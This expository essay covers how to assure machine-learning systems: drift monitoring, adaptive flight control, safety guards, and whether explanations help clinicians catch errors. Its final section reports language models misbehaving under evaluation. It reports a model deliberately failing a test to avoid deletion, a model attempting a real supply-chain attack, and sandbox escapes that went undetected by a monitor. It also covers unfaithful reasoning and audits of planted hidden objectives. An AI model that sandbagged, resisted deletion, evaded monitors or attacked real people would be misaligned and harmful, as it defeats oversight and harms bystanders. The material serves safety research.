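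| Group | False positive rate, before | False positive rate, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 38% | 70% | 64% | 60% |
| Privileged | 10% | 36% | 68% | 64% |

Accuracy fell by only four points in each group because the model missed fewer of the people who were arrested again, which offset most of the new false positives. Age was not among SHAP's top five inputs before or after the change, so an auditor who relied on the ranking would have had no warning. However, the model must have been predicting arrest for many more people than before, which an auditor could have found by counting its outputs, without using any explanation method.

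Zafar and colleagues propose combining several monitors and raising an alarm if any of them detects a change. Their system compares SHAP rankings, fits a small decision tree that imitates the model, tests whether the new data differ from the old, and estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. It raised an alarm in all 22 experiments, but the data had changed in every one, so a system that always raises an alarm would have done equally well. In several experiments, the model's performance had barely changed. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may cause too many false alarms and still needs testing on data where nothing is wrong.

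False alarms accumulate quickly when engineers monitor many quantities. If they test the scores of 25 inputs every day, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, they should expect one about every four days. With large samples, a statistical test will also detect differences too small to matter, so engineers need to decide how large a change has to be before they act on it.

Adjusting thresholds doesn't help when the correct answers change but the inputs don't. Suppose a hospital introduces a better breathing mask, and moderately sedated patients can now manage without the tube. Their records look the same as before, so the network's outputs and attributions don't change, but "continue ventilation" is now often wrong. Mougan and colleagues say that their method can't detect such a change, and neither can any other method without access to correct answers.

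An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to collect correct answers and test the model again. It is still unclear how well this works in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and related controls. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic use.

### Aircraft that learn in flight

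A retrained network stays fixed long enough for someone to test it, but an adaptive flight controller may change its parameters many times within a single flight. When the pilot commands a roll, the controller compares the aircraft's actual response with the intended one and adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference. This might keep a damaged aircraft flyable when a controller designed for an intact one could not.

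Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, when they tested adaptive control on the X-15 rocket plane. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reports that commercial aircraft used controllers that switch between settings for different flight conditions, but none that learn, and gives certification as the reason.

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA, examines why adaptive systems are hard to certify. Civil certification assumes that developers can completely specify a system's correct behaviour and verify it before the system operates. A controller that learns in flight doesn't fit this assumption, because part of its behaviour develops only when it meets the conditions it learns from.

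*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes two problems with testing an adaptive controller. The learned parameters can take infinitely many values, and testers can't show that the controller meets its requirements for all of them. Testers also can't tell what the correct result of a test is, because it depends on what the controller has learned so far, which they can't observe.

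Wilkinson and colleagues recommend relying less on tests and more on mathematical analysis, starting with a proof of stability. Engineers look for a quantity that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. If they can prove that it always decreases, the aircraft must settle down after a disturbance, for any permitted parameter values. The proof still holds as the system learns because it covers a whole range of parameters instead of one fixed set. It depends on assumptions about the aircraft, so Wilkinson and colleagues would also limit how far the parameters can move and add monitors that trigger a recovery when an assumption fails. They wanted a way to divide the possible learned states into groups that testers could treat alike, and a measure of how many groups the tests had covered, but knew of no technique for either.

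Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) have since flown such a controller on a Cessna Citation II, a certified type of passenger aircraft, as they describe in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*. Their controller repeatedly estimates a simple linear model of how the aircraft is responding and uses it to choose the next movement of the control surfaces. The team tested it in simulation, then with the real computer and on the ground, before flying it. They lowered the flaps or landing gear to change how the aircraft handled, as a safe substitute for damage.

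The team checked 11 of its 15 design requirements. The four it did not check were good behaviour in turbulence, the quality of the controller's response, engine failure and a quantitative assessment of how the aircraft handles for the pilot. Engine failure is one of the situations for which people want adaptive control. The team did check the requirement that engineers must be able to explain the learning process after the flight. Such explanations can help to correct the design, but they come too late to prevent a bad adjustment during the flight.

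Self-explaining systems are meant to detect relevant changes in their own behaviour and report the reasons for them as they operate. Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on them and found that most of the proposals were still concepts, with no standard way to evaluate them.

Certification has moved more slowly than flight testing. Konatala and colleagues write that the FAA has not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in American airspace. The FAA (2024) now distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. According to *Static vs. Dynamic*, an aviation newsletter article, each retrained version of a learned system must go through safety assurance again, which can take weeks or months. Unmanned Airspace reports that the rules proposed in 2025 by EASA, the European aviation regulator, leave reinforcement learning, the approach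 behind the Cessna controller, for a later extension.

### Limiting what the learned part can do

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by designing the aircraft so that its safety doesn't depend on the learning controller. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes one such design, Lui Sha's Simplex. The learning controller flies the aircraft within a set of safe conditions, and a conventional certified controller takes over at the boundary. Engineers have to draw the boundary early enough for the certified controller to recover from any point on it.

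Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examine how a design of this type could meet US military airworthiness criteria, under which a neural controller may be impossible to certify on its own. The design is meant to preserve the safety properties even if no one can verify the learned controller.

In the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such guards for AI systems generally. They compare the approach to older methods for using commercial software of unknown quality in critical systems. The overall safety argument can be strong even with very few assumptions about the learned part, so it can remain valid after updates that would invalidate tests, explanations and proofs about that part.

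The more a safety argument assumes about the learned controller, the less of it remains valid when the controller is updated. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous demand once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails to stop one such demand in 100,000. A dangerous demand then gets through about once in 100 million hours. If an update makes dangerous demands ten times more frequent, one gets through about once in 10 million hours, even though the guard is unchanged. The guard might also stop the new demands less reliably. To make a claim that holds after any update, the assessor has to assume that the controller can make any demand at any time, and show that the guard is reliable enough by itself.

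A guard is feasible when a simple program can recognise danger from measurements that don't depend on machine learning, and a safe action is available in time. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train, which can stop. Similarly, a drug pump could have a fixed maximum dose that no learned component can override.

Driverless cars are harder to guard because the guard has to locate other vehicles, which usually requires a learned model. The guard therefore has some of the weaknesses of the system it is guarding. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying less on any one model by using several different ones, dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined domains, and using explanations. A guard that uses machine learning can have a simpler guard of its own, and the outermost guard should be conventional software.

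The certified controller assumes an intact aircraft, so if the aircraft is damaged, handing control back to it could cause the crash that the learning controller was preventing. Rushby notes that engineers would have to remove the boundary in this case, but he considers an automatic switch for doing so impossible to certify and thinks pilots would never use a manual one, so the guard works best in normal flight, when an adaptive controller is least needed.

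The extubation network also has no fallback that is safe for every patient. A guard could block any recommendation to extubate a heavily sedated patient or one who needs a lot of oxygen, and this rule would still hold after every retraining. But blocking the recommendation means continuing ventilation, which also has risks. If a simple program could identify patients who are staying on the ventilator too long, the hospital wouldn't need the network. The clinician who reads the output therefore has to catch those errors.

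## Do explanations help operators catch errors that testing missed?

Testing before approval covers only a sample of patients. If the extubation network shows its reasons as well as its score, the clinician present for each later patient could check the output when making the decision, even for patients unlike any in the tests.

An explanation can help a clinician correct a network's error only if it looks different when the output is wrong, and an unfaithful explanation may not. The clinician also has to notice the difference, have time to investigate it and have the authority to overrule the network, as legal duties of human oversight are meant to ensure. The clinician's own decision then has to be better than the network's.

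Clinicians will also overrule some correct outputs, which can cancel the benefit. When the output is yes or no, every correct output that the clinician overrules becomes a new error. If the network is wrong on 5% of patients and the clinician catches half of these errors, the total number of errors rises once the clinician overrules more than 2.6% of the correct outputs. If the network is wrong on 1 patient in 1,000 and the clinician again catches half of the errors, the limit is about 1 in 2,000 correct outputs. These limits are higher if the errors that the clinician catches would have done more harm than the new ones. Overall accuracy is not enough to judge the benefit, so experiments have to measure separately how often people reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

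### Physicians and language models

Training and the freedom to ignore the AI don't fully protect physicians from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training in using AI. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment.

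In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied AI advice that came with reasons a physician could check. Their system, CORA, answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

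CORA's citations helped indicate whether its answers were right, though a citation doesn't describe how the model computed its answer. On 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Citations were misleading when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

| Situation | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
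|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row is the one relevant to catching errors, and it is based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign supportive sources at random. A physician who found a wrong answer tempting may have been quicker to see support for it, so the sources may not have caused all of the difference.

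*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares participants who saw only the AI's overall advice with others who also saw separate advice for each type of input data and an explanation in words. With the fuller display, participants accepted correct advice more often (77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%). Their decisions still improved overall because the AI was right about three quarters of the time, as these figures imply. The fuller display made people agree with the AI more, which helps when the system is mostly accurate, but it made them worse at catching the AI's errors, which is what the assurance argument relies on them to do.

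Quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) were misled less often. When their initial answer was correct, they abandoned it for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases. The comparable share for Chanda's physicians is 4.4%, counting every correct answer they changed to a wrong one. However, the quiz teams' figure rose above 10% when AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer, and the features of explanations that people trusted were not the ones that predicted a correct answer.

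### When the explanation shows the fault

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a trial in which the explanations often showed the error plainly, whereas explanations that hid the error could account for the results above. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with it, including three with deliberately biased models. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps as explanations. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from this in percentage points.

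| AI predictions | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| From the standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| From a biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The benefit of heatmaps with the biased models was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so heatmaps may help somewhat, but even a 7.2-point benefit would leave more than a third of the harm.

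The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. A developer who saw such heatmaps could edit the X-ray and run the model again, as the researchers did with the tag in the horse pictures, whereas a clinician with one patient and one heatmap has only the impression that something looks odd.

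That impression can also be wrong. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a scan that the AI correctly classified as malignant. Seven of eight readers thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven of the eight kept their initial diagnosis of a benign lump. This single case was chosen because it was controversial, but it shows how checking an AI's reasons can lead readers to reject a correct output and miss a cancer.

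Heatmaps also helped little in other studies of medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted about half of the AI's false diagnoses, and heatmaps led to more false diagnoses than any other format. But each physician saw only one incorrect diagnosis per format, so the ranking of formats is uncertain.

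### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

Heatmaps may be hard to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a model that anyone can follow, a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about an apartment. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the model's help. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

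People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's prices, but they were no better at following the model when it was right. Everyone then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected that price less than people who couldn't.

The likely reason is that the formula distracted them from the apartment. When the researchers added a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, people corrected the price more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that they used the formula to work out which apartments would fool the model, so the explanation that hindered people using the model one case at a time helped those designing the tests.

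*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people more than a much simpler aid, the AI's stated confidence. The study recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, which left room for each to correct the other. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI gave 88%.

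Explanations had two opposite effects that the near-identical averages don't show. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those errors unaided and learned to rely on the AI less.

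### What hundreds of experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments. It reports standardised differences, which are roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (+0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.23). Adding explanations to the AI's output made no significant difference.

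Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, combining the two gave a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, it gave a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one set of experiments, an AI recognised 73% of birds correctly, people 81% and the two together 90%. When the task was to classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people managed only 55%, and the combination reached 69%. People who are poor at a task are probably also poor at telling when the AI is wrong. This is awkward for assurance, because hospitals have most reason to buy a system that outperforms their staff.

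Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, they found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations went with larger gains over people alone. That is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors, since people would show the same gain if they simply followed a superior AI more often. The analysis is also exploratory, and the studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

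Both reviews may underestimate what people can learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that only 14% included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Explanations with this feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30 over the better of person and AI alone, and explanations without it with a loss of 0.31. The gain is uncertain because its interval includes zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally. Still, people may plausibly need to see which explanations accompany errors before they can use them as a warning. Staff using the extubation network would get such feedback mainly for patients who come off the ventilator.

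### When checking is cheap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow this easily. A maze is an exception, because following a proposed route to the exit is much quicker than finding one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and Jörke, 2022) used mazes to test the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. It varied both and found conditions in which explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

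Readers can sometimes check written arguments in this way too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people recovered from AI errors on LSAT questions most often when they were given explanations from a language model. On visual puzzles, they recovered least often with these explanations, although the differences there were not statistically significant. A reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, but may have to solve a visual puzzle again to know whether a description of its pattern is correct.

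The extubation network's explanations could make some errors easy to catch. Suppose the network recommends extubation mainly because the record lists the patient's sedation as zero, but the nurse can see that the patient is heavily sedated. The nurse can then spot the mistake in the record at a glance, and no test on past records would have revealed it. If the inputs are all correct but the network weighs them badly, however, the clinician has to assess the patient from scratch to catch the error. The explanation saves little of that work and may discourage the clinician from doing it.

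Designers can also ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as a family of designs that encourage users to consider the evidence for themselves. In one of the apartment experiments, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its formula were then no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who could not. Other details of that experiment also differed from the earlier ones, so the order may not fully explain the result.

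Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's does not always prevent operators from accepting its errors. The physicians in Chanda's study had all done so, but they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA's error. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared getting the AI's opinion first with getting it second. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

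A direct warning about a specific case may help more than an explanation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light marked which recommendations to doubt but did not explain how ChatGPT had reached them. It depends on the other models not making the same mistake as ChatGPT.

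### Testing the person and the system together

An assessor therefore can't assume that clinicians will catch errors because the screen shows an explanation. The assessor has to test clinicians using the network with its real display and a realistic workload. Planting errors reduces the number of trials needed. By the zero-failure bound, if clinicians catch 29 randomly chosen errors in a row, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90%. Suppose the network alone has passed 2,995 tests, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence. Together, the results support a claim, with about 90% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs is an error that the clinician misses. Showing that rate for the network alone, also with 90% confidence, would take about 23,000 tests.

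This is the best case for relying on people to provide assurance that testing the network can't, but the experiments above show catch rates well below 90%. If clinicians catch half of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors falls only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

The planted errors must also resemble the ones that remain in the network. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that language models may absorb from medical texts the same habits of thought that mislead clinicians, and concludes that each site must measure both the model and its clinicians on the same cases. Testing can make these shared weaknesses a bigger problem because clinicians judge the test outputs, so the errors that survive may be the ones clinicians tend to overlook.

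Planted errors are also usually far more common than the errors of a well-tested system. If a system fails once in 1,000 outputs, a clinician who reads 20 outputs a shift will see an average of one error every 50 shifts, and may have stopped looking by then. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The initial run of ten correct suggestions was short compared with the hundreds that a well-tested system would give between errors.

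Assessors should also report how operators respond to correct advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) tested people with deliberately misleading advice, which lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% among non-experts in an art task and from 51% to 44% among professionals in a dermatology task. In the art task, the people who did best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. A hospital could get its staff to catch more errors just by making them distrust all advice, and this would look like an improvement in a test that contained only planted errors.

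The result applies only to the network, staff and explanation format that the assessor tested. A retrained network may make errors that staff find harder to recognise, and new staff may be less able to recognise the original network's errors. A new explanation format also calls for another test, even if the network stays the same, because the display alone can change how often people override wrong advice.

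## Can the internals of large language models serve as evidence?

An assessor can plant errors in the extubation network's outputs and count how many the clinicians catch. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is harder to assess. The hospital might install one to answer questions, draft notes and order blood tests. Staff can type anything into it, and its answers to the same input may vary. It may also work as an agent, using tools such as a browser or the hospital's own software to carry out a task over many steps. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents already write and run code and collaborate with other agents on open-ended tasks. Each action changes the inputs that follow, so each test has to cover a whole task, and no clinician will check every step.

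### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the extubation network, a language model can sometimes tell a test case from a real one, and it may behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's model o3 took a chemistry test. A hidden note stated that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test.

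Newer models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI gave a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts against its developers' intentions. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which cites AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

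A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as usual. A count of passes doesn't show whether the model believed it was being tested, or whether that belief changed its behaviour. Suppose testers run 1,000 tasks without seeing any misbehaviour, and the model suspected a test in 960 of them. If suspicion has no effect on its behaviour, the zero-failure bound supports a failure rate below about 0.3%. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 40 passes count as evidence, and they support a rate below about 7%. More tests of the same sort would not settle which figure applies.

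Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which spreads malicious code through software that other people install, against real people with no connection to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do the same damage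 as one that doesn't care whether it harms people.

An assessor wants to know what difference the suspicion made in each case. Outputs alone rarely show this, so researchers also examine the model's written reasoning and its internal activity.

### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like an explanation of the answer, and a second model can read it as the first one works and flag signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in such monitoring alongside other safety methods, but acknowledges that it will miss some misbehaviour.

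To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that, on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

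Later measurements are higher. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which covers 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's experiments, so the choice of hints and the rule for counting a mention evidently matter a great deal. Even on the same answers, a different grading procedure lowered one model's rate from 81.0% to 71.9% and raised another's from 84.9% to 94.7%. The higher rates are therefore not clear evidence that models have become more likely to disclose what influenced their answers.

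At 70%, written reasoning can help an assessor find faults but cannot reliably rule them out. The experiments also measure only whether the model mentions one influence already known to the researchers, so reasoning that mentions the professor could still omit other influences. Even detailed reasoning may not be the right explanation. Mythos 5 wrote at length about why its targets were simulated, but an assessor who accepted that text as the explanation would have to ignore the model's answers to direct questions.

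A better argument for reading the chain of thought is that a model may need to write down intermediate steps to do a hard task, much as people need paper for long division. A harmful plan with many steps would then leave traces. But models can do more and more without writing. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Previously tested models managed only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when asked, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI told the models what to omit, so these tests don't show how often models omit content unprompted.

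OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the causes of both trends. Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and so can models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's figures, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

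The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The stage improved monitoring for three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. Developers would have to choose to use it, and to retest the model afterwards.

Monitoring only a model's actions is not an adequate substitute for examining its internals. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering a monitor of this kind, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 was tested without its safeguards and refused the task in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in at most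 about 16% of all runs. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### Finding a direction and changing it

While a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these numbers whether or not the model writes anything about its reasons. To find out whether a model represents "this is a test", they could proceed as follows:

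1. They write many pairs of prompts that are alike except that one of each pair looks like a test and the other like ordinary use.
2. They run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer.
3. They subtract the average for ordinary prompts from the average for test-like prompts. The difference is a direction, a list of numbers pointing from "ordinary" to "test".
4. They score new prompts by how far their activations lie along this direction.
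5. They add or subtract the direction while the model is working, which researchers call steering, and see whether its behaviour changes.
6. They repeat the last step with random directions of the same size, as a control.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for test-like prompts and (1, 1) for ordinary ones. The direction is then (2, 0). To score a prompt, we multiply its numbers by the matching numbers in the direction and add the results. The test-like average scores 6 and the ordinary average scores 2. A new prompt with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5, so it resembles a test. Subtracting the direction changes its activations to (0.5, 4) and its score to 1.

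The intervention in step 5 is essential because a high score shows only that the activations contain information about testing, which the model may not use. If subtracting the direction changes the behaviour and subtracting random directions doesn't, that is evidence that the information affects what the model does. The evidence is imperfect because the subtraction may affect more than the intended concept. In the example, the new score of 1 is also below the average for ordinary prompts, so the model has been pushed past its usual state. A large enough push can cause odd behaviour for the same reason that a black square in a chest X-ray can change a network's answer.

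This procedure works only for a concept that somebody has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders, which turn activations into a list of features, are meant to find concepts that nobody has specified in advance. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and can then strengthen or suppress it in the same way as a direction.

Natural language autoencoders go further and produce sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a set of activations in words, and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Accurate reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activations. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers check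 their findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can test whether such tools help by giving a model a hidden objective and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the programs that grade answers during training, including by exploiting their known flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data discovered the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed to find it.

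This was an important demonstration that auditors can find a hidden objective, but it provides little evidence about how much the internals contributed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. Only one of the four teams failed, and even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with restricted access.

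Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compare the tools separately and on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent (Claude Haiku 4.5), investigated every model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses each time. The table gives some of its success rates.

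| Tools available to the auditor | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus opening words that the model must continue in its answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use only inputs and outputs. A helper model generates many varied prompts for each of them, and without that help they did no better than chat alone. Tools that use the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had received the milder training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

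Part of the problem lay with the auditing agent. Sheshadri and colleagues examined the tools' output separately and found that some tools produced good clues, but that the agent used them too little, couldn't separate the clues from noise or didn't turn the clues into the right hypothesis. A stronger agent might do better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents equipped with natural language autoencoders outperform others in auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and can succeed without the model's training data. So the poor result for sparse autoencoders doesn't extend to every method that reads activations.

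Results from planted secrets also may not carry over to faults that arise in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers implant these behaviours with a narrow burst of extra training, and results can depend heavily on how they do it. AuditBench supports this concern, because the same hidden behaviour was easier or harder to find depending on the training method.

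### Use before release

Developers have nevertheless begun to use internal evidence in real assessments, mostly to investigate test recognition. They publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and how the company tested it.

Anthropic's researchers found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that were associated with recognising a test, and suppressed them during the model's evaluations. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, which indicates that part of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the test. The hypothetical 1,000 passes lacked this sort of evidence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites the work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as an influence on his team's research direction.

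In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, natural language autoencoders revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it, even in its chain of thought.

For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure is narrower than the one behind AISI's 96%, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought.

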